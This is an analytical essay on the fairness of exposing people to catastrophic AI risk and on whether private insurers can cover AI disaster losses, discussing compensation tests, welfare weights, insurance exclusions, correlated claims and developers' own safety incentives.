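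Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, no precaution would reduce that chance, and the project would earn its developer's owners $12 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society comes out $2 billion ahead on average. The project should therefore go ahead if only efficiency matters, but someone could still object that it is unfair.

### The compensation test

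Cost-benefit analysis often relies on a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper but cost landowners money. Some economists denied that anyone could objectively compare a shopper's gain with a landowner's loss. According to *Welfare Economics*, an encyclopedia article, Kaldor thought his test made that comparison unnecessary. He left politicians to decide whether the winners should actually pay.

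The $12 billion project passes the test if people will accept their expected loss as compensation. If the disaster would cost 100 million people $10,000 each, the expected loss is $100 a person. The owners could pay everyone $100 and keep $2 billion. But the project passes even if they pay nothing. Even if they did pay, $100 would be little help to someone who had lost $10,000.

If the risk were insurable at a price equal to the expected loss, each person could use the $100 to buy a policy that paid the full $10,000. But no insurer would promise $1 trillion against a single event. After the disaster, the victims could share the developer's $50 billion of assets and perhaps $20 billion of insurance, or $700 each. The gap between what winners could pay in theory and what victims would get is therefore largest for uninsurable risks.

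Defenders of the test can reply that someone who loses from one policy will gain from others, so nearly everyone benefits in the long run. This is reasonable for policies with small and frequent effects. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why it fails for the largest losses. A seat-belt law reliably saves lives because road accidents are so common that chance evens out, but no number of other good decisions could offset a nuclear war.

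### When the losers are dead

The test has a deeper problem when a project would kill people. In *Trying to value a life*, Broome (1978) points out that money is no use to a dead person, so no sum can compensate someone for being killed immediately. If officials measured the cost of a death by the compensation it required, that cost would be infinite, and any project that killed someone would fail the test unless it also saved lives.

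Economists usually avoid this result by valuing the risk of death instead of death itself. Most people will accept a small extra risk for a modest payment, and officials can add up those payments. Broome traces the method to the economist E. J. Mishan and argues that it takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. He imagines a computer that has put the names of a project's future victims in a sealed box. If officials opened the box, the victims would refuse any payment and the project would fail. If the box stayed shut, everyone would accept a small sum and the project would pass, although the people named inside would die. The method could also rank a project that killed a thousand unknown people above one that killed a single known person.

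There is another flaw when risks are very small. If people treated a 1 in 10 million chance of death as no chance at all, they would ask for no compensation for bearing it. A country of 50 million could then kill five people at random and record no cost. The same chance of human extinction would mean 800 expected deaths among the world's 8 billion people, and that would also be recorded as no cost.

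Broome's examples are most persuasive for projects that are certain to kill somebody. A project with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe will probably kill nobody, so officials who pay people for the risk do not know that the payment will be inadequate. Broome would answer that knowing only a probability is still a form of ignorance. But if every payment for risk were unfair, it would be hard to justify paying firefighters extra for dangerous work.

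In his view, money is a poor measure of death, just as roses are a poor measure of a major loss because no number of them could compensate for it. He does not conclude that a life is infinitely valuable, or that projects that cause deaths are always wrong. The compensation test can show that a project is worthwhile if the winners really do compensate the losers, but it can never show that a project is wrong. For a lethal risk, it therefore supports neither regulation nor inaction, and officials need another way to decide.

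*Regulation, Compensation, and the Loss of Life* (2012) also argues that it is much harder than economists usually think for policies likely to cause deaths to meet the test. In *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Coplan (2018) proposes requiring compensation in rules based on cost-benefit analysis. His example is the American limit on arsenic in drinking water. Because a stricter limit would have cost public water suppliers too much, regulators accepted that some people would get cancer, and the victims received no compensation.

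This kind of compensation would be hard to direct to the right people. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Fifteen people fall ill instead of ten, but nobody can tell which five the chemical harmed. A fund could pay each of the fifteen a third of their loss. After a catastrophe, the victims might be easy to identify, but the fund would be far too small.

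### Exposing people to risk without their consent

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that the largest risks from AI could depend mainly on a few decisions by companies, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a model. Most of the people at risk have no part in those decisions. Many critics of AI companies object to this even when the companies decide carefully.

Hansson's account of risk supports them up to a point. He thinks everyone has a right not to face risks that other people create, but that good enough reasons can override that right. He considers five rules for when it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk.

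| It is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if | Problem |
|---|---|
| 1. The benefit to anyone outweighs the risk | One person can bear the danger for another's profit |
| 2. The benefit to that person outweighs the risk | It would stop almost all traffic and industry |
| 3. Rule 2 holds, or several people face the same risk under an arrangement that benefits that person | People cannot exchange one kind of risk for another |
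| 4. The risk is part of a social system for risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | One class could face nearly all the danger in return for a tiny gain |
| 5. Rule 4 holds and the system is equitable | Someone still has to define "equitable" |

The compensation test is close to rule 1. Requiring everyone's consent would be at least as strict as rule 2, and the usual objection is that it would make normal life impossible. A pedestrian could forbid a stranger to drive because his car puts her at risk without benefiting her, and he could likewise forbid her to heat her house with coal. Hansson says people with such vetoes would all block one another.

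Hansson doubts that a theory based on rights can justify requiring consent only for risks above a certain size. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who noted that under such theories, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If a tiny theft violates rights, it is hard to explain why a tiny probability of harm does not. Hansson also objects to the alternative of asking what people would agree to under fair conditions, because cautious people and gamblers would agree to different things.

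Hansson settles on rule 5 as a preliminary answer. Someone who lives near one factory may never use its products but may buy goods from another factory, whose neighbours face a similar risk. Everyone can gain from such exchanges without agreeing to each one. Hansson must judge this advantage in advance, because people killed by driving, for example, do not turn out to have gained from it. Unlike Broome, he therefore allows some lethal risks based on what people can expect beforehand.

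Frontier AI does not automatically fail rule 5, because the people it puts at risk may also benefit from it. But it is harder to justify than driving, because most people can expose others to the risks of driving in return, while only a few companies can build frontier models. People also can't move away from a global catastrophe, as they might from a nearby factory.

The size of the risk also matters. Hansson reports that the chances of death most often proposed as too small to worry about are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, though he presents these as levels people accept, not as objective limits. If AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a tenth of humanity, each person's chance of dying would be 1 in 10,000, ten times the higher of these levels.

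Regulation could partly substitute for individual consent, because citizens have at least some influence over a risk limit set by an elected government. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats how to define acceptable risk for frontier AI as an unsolved problem, and lists affected members of the public among those who should help to solve it. But a government represents only its own citizens, and an AI disaster could also kill people in other countries who had no say in the limit.

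### Gains for some, losses for everyone

A second complaint is that some people get too little in return for the risk they bear, whether or not they agreed to it. In Hansson's example, a polluting factory in Sweden does the country as a whole more good than harm, but the people next door bear all the health risk and get only a small share of the money.

Suppose AI is worth $800 billion a year to the world's 8 billion people, and the 1 per cent who own it or use it most receive 90 per cent of that. They each gain $9,000 a year, while everyone else gains about $10. If AI also gave everybody a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year, anyone in the larger group who would want more than $10 to accept that risk would lose overall, even though the average gain is $100. Those who thought $10 was enough could still complain that others received 900 times as much for the same risk.

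These shares are invented, and the real ones may be much more equal. Many people use AI systems for free, and cheaper goods or better medicines could help people who never use AI. A global catastrophe would clearly harm nearly everyone, but how widely the gains will spread is an empirical question. If they spread widely enough, this complaint becomes much weaker.

The standard way of valuing deaths can worsen unfairness between countries. *The value of life in the social cost of carbon* (2024) criticises the EPA's method of estimating the damage from climate change. People in rich countries can pay more to reduce their risk of dying, so the method values their lives more highly than lives in poor countries. The EPA defends this with the Kaldor-Hicks test, which the article describes as long discredited. Bressler and Heal (2022) point out in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*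 that the choice of method greatly affects the estimated cost of carbon emissions.

Using the same method to estimate the harm from an AI disaster would give the least weight to the people who had probably gained least from AI. A British appraisal would usually exclude foreign deaths. A national backstop might likewise compensate only domestic victims, so a poor country could suffer as much as a rich one and receive nothing.

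### How appraisal can count distribution

The Green Book treats equity as a possible reason for a policy, and it also has a method for giving more weight to gains and losses among poorer people. An extra pound makes more difference to a poor household than to a rich one. Officials can therefore multiply each group's gains and losses by a welfare weight:

Welfare weight = (national income ÷ group's income)^elasticity

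The elasticity measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. At 0, a pound counts the same for everyone. The UK government's guidance of February 2026 uses an elasticity of 1.3 and compares median incomes, adjusted for household size. In their review that June, Freeman and Groom recommended using 1.25 and comparing mean incomes or consumption. At 1.25, a loss to someone with half the reference income counts about 2.4 times (2^1.25) as much as the same loss to someone on that income.

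Suppose an AI system benefits its owners and customers by £100 million and costs another group £60 million in lost earnings. The owners and customers have twice the national mean income, and the people in the other group have half of it. Each person's loss is small compared with their income.

| | Owners and customers | Poorer group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.42 | 2.38 | |
| Effect without weights | +£100 million | −£60 million | +£40 million |
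| Effect with weights | +£42 million | −£143 million | −£101 million |
| Effect with weights if the winners pay £60 million in compensation | +£17 million | £0 | +£17 million |

The system passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the winners could pay the £60 million in compensation, whether or not they do. With distributional weights, the system is worthwhile only if they actually pay enough of it.

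Using the current elasticity of 1.3 would change the weighted total only from −£101 million to −£107 million. The choice of average can matter more. In Freeman and Groom's simulation of British incomes, the current formula gives the poorest fifth a weight of about 2.7, while comparing each person's income with the national mean and then averaging their weights gives about 4.1. Officials who use weights must already show the unweighted result too. Freeman and Groom want officials to show a weighted result whenever a policy's effects on different groups are materially unequal.

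Weights are much less informative about a disaster that kills rich and poor alike. They exist because a pound is worth less to a rich person, but a rich person loses no less by dying. If officials value lives by what people would pay for safety, and that amount rises in proportion to income, then a value of £2 million for someone on the mean national income implies £4 million for someone with twice that income and £1 million for someone with half of it. Weights change those two values to about £1.7 million and £2.4 million. This makes lives count roughly equally, so the weighted loss from a disaster that killed everybody would depend mostly on the number of deaths.

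The weights can still change the cost that officials count for preventing the disaster. If a safety rule costs people with twice the mean income £1 billion, the weighted cost is £420 million.

### People who have not been born

Later generations could suffer from an AI disaster for centuries without any say in the decisions that caused it. Freeman and Groom want officials to show a policy's undiscounted effects in each period, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately. Ministers would then see how much of the loss fell on later generations but would still have to decide how much that mattered.

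The complaint is strongest when a disaster leaves survivors in a permanently worse world, such as one where an engineered disease keeps returning. People today could make up for smaller dangers by leaving their descendants better medicine and more wealth. Someone who inherited a cure for cancer along with a slightly more dangerous world might think the exchange was fair.

It is harder to say who extinction would be unfair to, apart from the people it killed. Those who would have been born later would never exist, so extinction could not make them worse off. Broome makes the related point that utilitarian calculations seem to treat the dead as if they still had some level of wellbeing. A similar difficulty can arise when humanity survives. Major decisions about technology affect who meets and has children, so people in a damaged future might owe their existence to the decision that damaged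 it. Many philosophers think losing all future lives would be terrible, but their reason may be the value of those lives rather than fairness to anyone.

### Claims of fairness on both sides

Many economists think governments should choose the regulations that produce the largest total gain and help the losers through taxes and benefits. Some add that welfare weights, which count a gain for more when it goes to a poorer person, are subjective. Freeman and Groom reply that official discounting already relies on a similar weight, because it gives less value to an extra pound when people are richer. Leaving distribution to the tax system is reasonable for lost wages, as long as the government actually helps the people who lose them. It doesn't work for lethal risks, because the government can't compensate people who have died.

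Another objection is that people can use fairness to argue for opposite policies. Slower AI might harm the poor most if, for example, it delayed medical advice in countries with few doctors. The weights can support this argument too. If a safety rule cost owners with twice the mean income £1 billion and users with half the mean income £200 million, the users' loss would be larger after weighting, at about £476 million compared with about £420 million for the owners.

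This objection shows that fairness does not automatically favour regulation. Supporters of a rule can reply that a standard for new frontier models need not affect existing tools. The government could also subsidise poor people's access to tools that the rule made more expensive, but that would answer the objection only if it actually did so. Relying on a merely possible subsidy would repeat the mistake of the compensation test.

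### Where fairness and efficiency conflict

Fairness can justify intervention even when a risky project is expected to benefit society overall. In the opening example, society gains $2 billion on average, but the people at risk can still demand a share of the $12 billion, a say in the decision, or a limit on the danger. Hansson holds that whoever creates a risk must be able to justify exposing each particular person to it, as well as show that it is worth taking overall. The Green Book places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a regulation, and Hansson's requirement could shift more of it to developers.

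Choosing the fairer option can also lead to more deaths. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory that only one available repairman can fix. If the factory sends him in, he has a 90 per cent chance of dying. If it releases the gas instead, 10,000 neighbours each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and about ten of them will probably die. Sending the repairman would mean about nine fewer deaths on average, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman.

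Fairness can also justify less regulation than efficiency does when a tiny risk is spread across everyone. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction would give each person a risk no greater than the stricter of the limits Hansson reports, so few people would individually have much to complain about. But the total would be 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify spending a great deal to remove the risk. Efficiency may therefore be a better argument than fairness for regulating catastrophes of very low probability. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, each person's risk would be a hundred times the higher limit, and both arguments would support strict rules.

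## Can catastrophic AI losses be insured?

Supporters of compulsory insurance, of a public backstop and of rules that apply before harm occurs disagree partly about how much of the loss from an AI catastrophe private insurers could cover. If insurers could cover most of it, premiums would make developers pay for the danger they create, and the government would have little reason to act as an insurer. If they could cover almost none, a developer's premium would barely reflect the worst harm the developer could cause. How much insurers could cover depends on the size of the loss and on whether it hits one company or thousands at once.

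### Generative AI on Berliner's criteria

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang 2025), published in October 2025 by the Geneva Association, whose members are chief executives of insurance companies, compares generative AI with Berliner's nine criteria for an insurable risk. It singles out three that generative AI fails: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what customers and insurers know. CSIS counts five other criteria as under strain and one as met. One passage of the CSIS paper lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the three failures, but the Geneva Association report names average loss.

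| Criterion | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures happen by chance |
| Maximum possible loss | Fails: faulty code could disrupt a great many services |
| Average loss | Fails: a single incident can bring large fines and damage to reputation |
| Loss exposure | Data are scarce, but losses should become frequent enough to study in the medium term |
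| Information | Fails: insurers struggle to check how customers manage the risk |
| Premium | Uncertainty raises the price, perhaps beyond what small firms can afford |
| Cover limits | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Harmful or biased content may make some kinds of cover unacceptable |
| Legal restrictions | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues call these verdicts subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. They considered only losses to businesses and left harm to society for others to study. Their assessment therefore covers a chatbot that gives customers wrong advice but not an engineered pandemic. A catastrophe would do worse on at least one criterion, because insurers can expect many chatbot errors to learn from but very few disasters.

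AI's failure to meet the average-loss criterion may be less serious than it looks. CSIS illustrates it with losses such as the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed after its chatbot invented a refund policy, a $25 million fraud in which criminals used AI to imitate a company's executives, and the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. But an insurer could sell separate policies for bad advice, fraud and copyright claims, and each would cover a narrower range of losses.

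The information problem is harder, though audits and tests could reduce it. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who help buy insurance for businesses in six countries. They found that firms that used generative AI most, or had already suffered a severe failure, were the most eager to insure. This could be adverse selection, or heavy users may have more to insure. The second explanation need not be a problem for an insurer that can see how much a customer uses AI and charge accordingly.

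More than 90 per cent of the respondents wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for it. For a firm that spends $200,000 a year on insurance, 10 per cent would be $20,000. Trout reports that liability policies for technology companies typically cost 0.3 to 3 per cent of the sum insured, so $20,000 would buy between about $0.7 million and $6.7 million of cover. The survey is good evidence of demand for protection against everyday failures, but it provides little evidence of what anyone would pay to insure a catastrophe.

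### Insurers that exclude AI and insurers that name it

American insurers, including AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, have been asking state regulators for permission to stop covering AI. Regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of the requests, according to an April 2026 news report that CSIS cites. W. R. Berkley's wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the company could refuse to pay merely because a plaintiff had alleged that AI was involved.

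The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, made the change easier with optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies (forms CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08), which took effect in January 2026. Hindustan Times reports that Verisk, the office's parent company, is considering other exclusions, including one for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human supervision.

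An insurer that files for an exclusion may never use it. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase over time, but it says it has no plans to apply its exclusion. A spokesman said the company adopts the standard forms automatically. Customers' brokers are also resisting exclusions. The head of insurance broking at Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said Marsh would advise clients to avoid insurers that did so. Insurers have therefore withdrawn less cover than the filings suggest, but the filings let them withdraw it quickly after a bad year.

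CSIS also counts the gaps in existing policies, using a table that Jia and colleagues adapted from work by the broker Aon. The table compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, the insurance covers the loss in 13, offers limited cover in 9 and excludes the loss in 90 unless the customer adds it to the policy. This 80 per cent exclusion rate exaggerates the problem, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. But some of the losses are excluded by all eight kinds of insurance.

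Some insurers have instead added cover for AI, often through cyber insurance. AXA XL has added an explicit generative AI extension to its cyber policies. The extension covers losses from contaminated training data, from the careless use of material without permission, and from breaches of the EU's AI Act. It mainly helps companies that build their own models, so a firm that only uses ChatGPT may gain nothing from it. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. Underwriters at Beazley now ask customers how they govern their use of AI before agreeing to cover them.

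Exclusions are consistent with either a growing market or a disappearing one. Insurers removed cover for hacking from general policies before they built a separate cyber market, and they may be doing the same with AI. Trout and colleagues consider exclusions a healthy correction, because the old policies covered AI without charging for it. Whether customers end up better protected depends on how much of the lost cover they can buy back.

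### Cover that nobody priced

Most of insurers' AI risk still comes from policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 silent cover made up more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, a figure that Hindustan Times attributes to Aon. The figure can only be a rough estimate, because insurers cannot precisely measure exposure they have not asked customers about.

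Insurers already carry a large amount of AI risk through silent cover, but that does not mean they have found a way to price it. In a survey of the Lloyd's of London market, nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so some of the gap may not be real. If the underwriters are too optimistic, however, their premiums are too low, and they will discover this when claims arrive.

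### Cover on sale compared with possible losses

Policies written specifically for AI have low coverage limits. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and CSIS puts the highest limits in the specialist market at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Specialist AI policy, highest limits | $25 million to $50 million |
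| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks, October 2025 | Up to $300 million |
| Most that Trout's contacts thought insurers would sell a developer for catastrophes | About $500 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Insured losses from the attacks of September 2001 | $32.5 billion (2001 dollars) |
| AI disaster in a scenario by Trout and colleagues | About $100 billion in direct damage |

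OpenAI's reported cover would pay 0.3 per cent of a $100 billion loss, and Munich Re's limit would pay 0.05 per cent. According to Hindustan Times, the head of Testudo, which insures AI risks, says the billions of dollars of cover that the largest developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Specialist insurers quoted in the same article put those developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies that sell AI insurance benefit from publicising the shortage, but Aon, which arranges cover for developers, also says the industry lacks the capacity.

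American insurers could afford to offer higher limits, since their $1.1 trillion of spare capital is more than 3,000 times OpenAI's reported cover. But they will not commit that money to a risk they cannot estimate, particularly one that could produce many claims at once.

### One faulty model and thousands of claims

Insurers distinguish between a single large claim, such as one for $400 million, which the market could absorb, and thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one faulty model. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, quoted by CSIS, said insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". If 10,000 businesses each claimed $5 million, an unremarkable amount for a single claim, the total would be $50 billion.

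Correlated claims make cover more expensive because the insurer must hold more money for bad years. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 in 100 chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and needs $190 million to cover a 1-in-200 bad year. Now suppose that a third of the customers use the same AI model, and that about once a century the model develops a fault that causes a further $10 million claim from each of them. The insurer's expected payments rise by only about a third, to $133 million, but it now needs about $3.4 billion to cover a 1-in-200 year, 18 times as much as before.

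Developers' contracts can turn one developer's mistake into claims on the insurance policies of thousands of its customers. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that paid $200,000 and lost $10 million through a faulty model could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI, and would claim the rest from its own insurer. The large developers exempt copyright and similar claims from such limits, but not claims for injuries, fraud or cyberattacks.

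Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a model supplier's failure, at least for now. In the example, the exclusion would bring the sum needed for a bad year back to $190 million and make the remaining cover affordable. It would also leave all the affected customers without cover if the shared model failed. The market could therefore grow quickly while insuring very little catastrophic risk.

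### The July 2026 study and its $100 billion scenario

Trout and colleagues make this recommendation in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the most optimistic detailed account of what insurers could achieve. It draws on surveys, public records of AI incidents, the history of other kinds of insurance and the judgement of its contributors. They think businesses could buy billions of dollars of explicit cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers shared data, agreed on standards and tested systems before insuring them.

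Trout and his co-authors expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above it. Trout and three of the co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several others work for the insurers QBE and Generali or for Aon. They would profit from the market they say is possible, so their pessimism about the largest losses is more persuasive than their optimism about smaller ones.

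The $100 billion in the table is hypothetical. Trout and colleagues imagine a disaster that does about that much direct damage and then costs the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, as insurers withdraw cover, investors sell, businesses stop adopting AI and governments react. They do not estimate how likely this is. Insurance for the full $100 billion would pay for damage to policyholders, but not for the trillions in lost growth. The argument for cover at that scale is that it might prevent some of the panic.

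Their company also estimates that poor insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion in output over ten years by slowing the adoption of AI. It started with an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI would raise American output by 5.4 per cent, and scaled that gain by a score for how ready the country is for AI. It then assumed how far insurance would move the score, without using any evidence about the actual effect of insurance, so the estimate depends on that assumption.

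The study's analysis of incidents is more useful. The company built an index of incidents from public incident databases, lawsuits and developers' disclosures, and an index of usage from message counts, business spending and the volume of text that models process. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage grew by about 350 per cent a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80 per cent over the two years.

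The falling rate of failures is encouraging for insurers of ordinary failures, although Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and mix very different events. The total number of incidents still quadrupled, so an insurer that kept a customer's premium fixed while the customer's use of AI grew would have lost money. A falling rate of small failures also does not show that large ones are becoming less likely, and the worst cases became more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026.

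### How insurers have priced new catastrophes before

Insurers have struggled to price the risks of new technologies before, and have sometimes learned to price them well. Trout reviews their record in cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism insurance, and finds both failures and successes.

The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, covered little and had very low limits. CSIS estimates that the market took about twenty years to mature. From 2015 to 2017, according to Trout, only about 5 per cent of the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies paid out more than they collected in premiums, and even they rarely paid out more than 130 per cent of that amount.

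Trout takes this as a sign that insurers price cyber catastrophes fairly well. But he also says that insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60 per cent of premiums, and that a lower figure, such as the 32 per cent of 2017, suggests overpricing. A few years of low losses are not enough to show whether cyber insurers charged too much that year or charged correctly for a catastrophe that did not happen.

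Insurers also did well because their policies covered little. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout estimates the insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, and Trout and colleagues estimate the total US loss at tens of billions. By these estimates, insurers covered less than a tenth of the loss. The event barely affected premiums, but most of those who lost money bore the loss themselves.

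Insurers that had planned for a pandemic fared better during COVID-19 than those that had not. Life insurers, which already used records of past epidemics to estimate how many extra deaths to prepare for, came through fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Cyber insurers also suffered, because criminals exploited people's fear and the sudden move to working from home. The biggest surprises came from policies that nobody had thought of as pandemic insurance. Silent cover could similarly lead to AI claims under policies that were never meant to cover AI.

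Nuclear power is the strongest case for the optimists. Insurers' early estimate of how often reactors would suffer serious damage proved far more accurate than the government's. They also seem to judge individual plants well, since the surcharges they add after inspections correlate with the regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. Over time they have passed less of the risk to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence. But although experience has made them better at pricing the first layer of losses from a nuclear accident, the most they will cover has not risen substantially since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

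Insurers have handled terrorism risk badly. Before September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2001 attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, out of a total cost of about $80 billion. Afterwards, insurers either withdrew cover or raised prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Specialist companies now model the risk of terrorism, but underwriters say they are very unsure of the results.

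Trout concludes that insurers cope with risks they recognise, even when they cannot measure them precisely, but fail when they have not thought of the risk. He adds that governments and businesses were as surprised as insurers by the lockdowns and the 2001 attacks. The distinction makes sense in hindsight but is hard to apply beforehand. Insurers recognised the risk of pandemics, for instance, but did not foresee how one would affect their cyber business. Researchers have named many possible AI disasters, from engineered diseases to attacks on power grids, so few insurers could say they had never thought of them, but they could still fail to foresee how one would lead to a claim.

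Private insurers did not cover most of a very large catastrophe for long in any of the four cases. Where they succeeded, low limits and exclusions usually protected them from the worst outcomes. These cases suggest that insurers can learn to price part of a new risk, but give little reason to expect them to take on all of it.

### What data and standards could change

Shared records have made some risks much easier to insure. After malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, insurers opened confidential claims files to the profession, which studied them and published safer methods. Trout and colleagues report that doctors who adopted these methods paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Insurers and researchers widely credit this work with much of the fall, though other improvements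 in medicine may have contributed.

AI changes too fast for insurers to copy this exactly. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI developers go from building a system to learning from its use in about eight months, compared with about ten years for carmakers. They hope this will let insurers learn more quickly too. But in the two decades the anaesthetists took, developers would replace their models about thirty times, and most of the old claims would concern systems no longer in use. A shorter cycle also does not make once-a-century disasters more frequent, so insurers would learn faster about common failures than about catastrophes.

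Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely on tests as well as past claims. An insurer would use a system's test results and amount of use to estimate the expected loss, adjust the estimate for the safeguards and the industry, and add a charge for failures that could hit many customers at once. Some of this already works on a small scale. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating the tool. Tests can also reveal differences that a questionnaire would miss. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from comparable models by several developers, the results varied widely, apparently because some developers had better safeguards.

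The charge for simultaneous failures is the hardest part of the premium to set, because testing one system reveals little about how thousands of copies would fail together. Insurers would need to know which customers depend on which model, but many insurers do not ask. They would also need records of near misses. CSIS wants the federal government to run an incident database modelled on the one for aviation. It considers this the cheapest of its proposals and the one the others depend on.

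The cover that developers can buy over the next few years would help to settle whether catastrophic AI losses are insurable. If a leading developer could buy $5 billion of cover from independent insurers, and the policy covered a fault that affected all its customers, those who think such losses are uninsurable would have been too pessimistic. The same amount of cover would be much weaker evidence if it excluded shared faults. If limits for developers stayed near $300 million after insurers had several years of incident data and reliable tests, that would be evidence against those who think the losses can be insured.

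A large loss would also be informative, mostly because it would show whether insurers kept selling cover in the following year. In 2001 they had enough money to pay claims but stopped selling cover. None of this would show the probability of a disaster far larger than any that had happened.

### Insurability by size of loss

| Size of loss | Who could cover it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $50 million at one company | Specialist insurers, already | Exclusions in ordinary policies, and the price for small firms |
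| $50 million to $500 million at one company | Several insurers together, for a few large buyers | Insurers cannot easily check a customer's safeguards |
| $500 million to $50 billion, or thousands of smaller claims at once | Perhaps insurers, an industry mutual and investors together | Customers share the same few models, and data are scarce |
| More than $50 billion | Mainly governments, with private insurers paying the first part | The loss is too large for insurers to balance against other business |
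| Existential catastrophe | Nobody | No one would be left to pay or to claim |

The first two rows describe losses that insurers already cover for some customers, so the disagreement is mostly about price and policy wording. A small loss belongs in the third row if it hits enough companies at the same time. A $40 million claim is routine for a large insurer, but a thousand such claims from one faulty model would total $40 billion.

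Better data and standards could make the most difference in the third row. Insurers could require customers to have a backup model ready, or limit how many of their customers depend on the same supplier. This cover is expensive because losses in the worst year could be so large, and both measures would reduce them. Even then, insurers might cover only the lower part of the range. Trout and colleagues think a loss in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers but not exceed what they could pay, and insurers survived a loss of that size in 2001.

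Their $50 billion boundary is a judgement, and it might rise after a few profitable decades, but probably not enough to cover the largest disasters. An insurer with a fixed limit would pay the same amount whether the damage came to $60 billion or $6 trillion, so its premium would give a developer no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one.

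## Do AI developers have enough reason of their own to prevent catastrophe?

Even if insurance premiums give developers little reason to prevent the largest disasters, they might be careful anyway, because a disaster would hurt them too. If developers already bear most of the danger they create, the externality is small and the case for intervention is much weaker.

### What a developer could lose

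The largest developers have a lot to lose. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The article's Chinese edition reports that the sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. A disaster could destroy most of that value even if no court awarded damages.

Trout cites a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Because those profits make up most of an AI company's value, its owners have more reason to avoid an accident that would bankrupt it than if they stood to lose only its present assets.

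But a company can also fail by running out of money. If managers fear that more than an accident, the model predicts they will spend even less on safety than a judgment-proof firm would, because every dollar they spend on precautions brings bankruptcy closer. Trout also cites studies in which firms with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. Anthropic's $81.3 billion should ease that pressure, but smaller developers that lose money every month still face it.

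Customers and recruits can punish carelessness too. A bank can switch to a competitor if it learns that a model leaked another client's files. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

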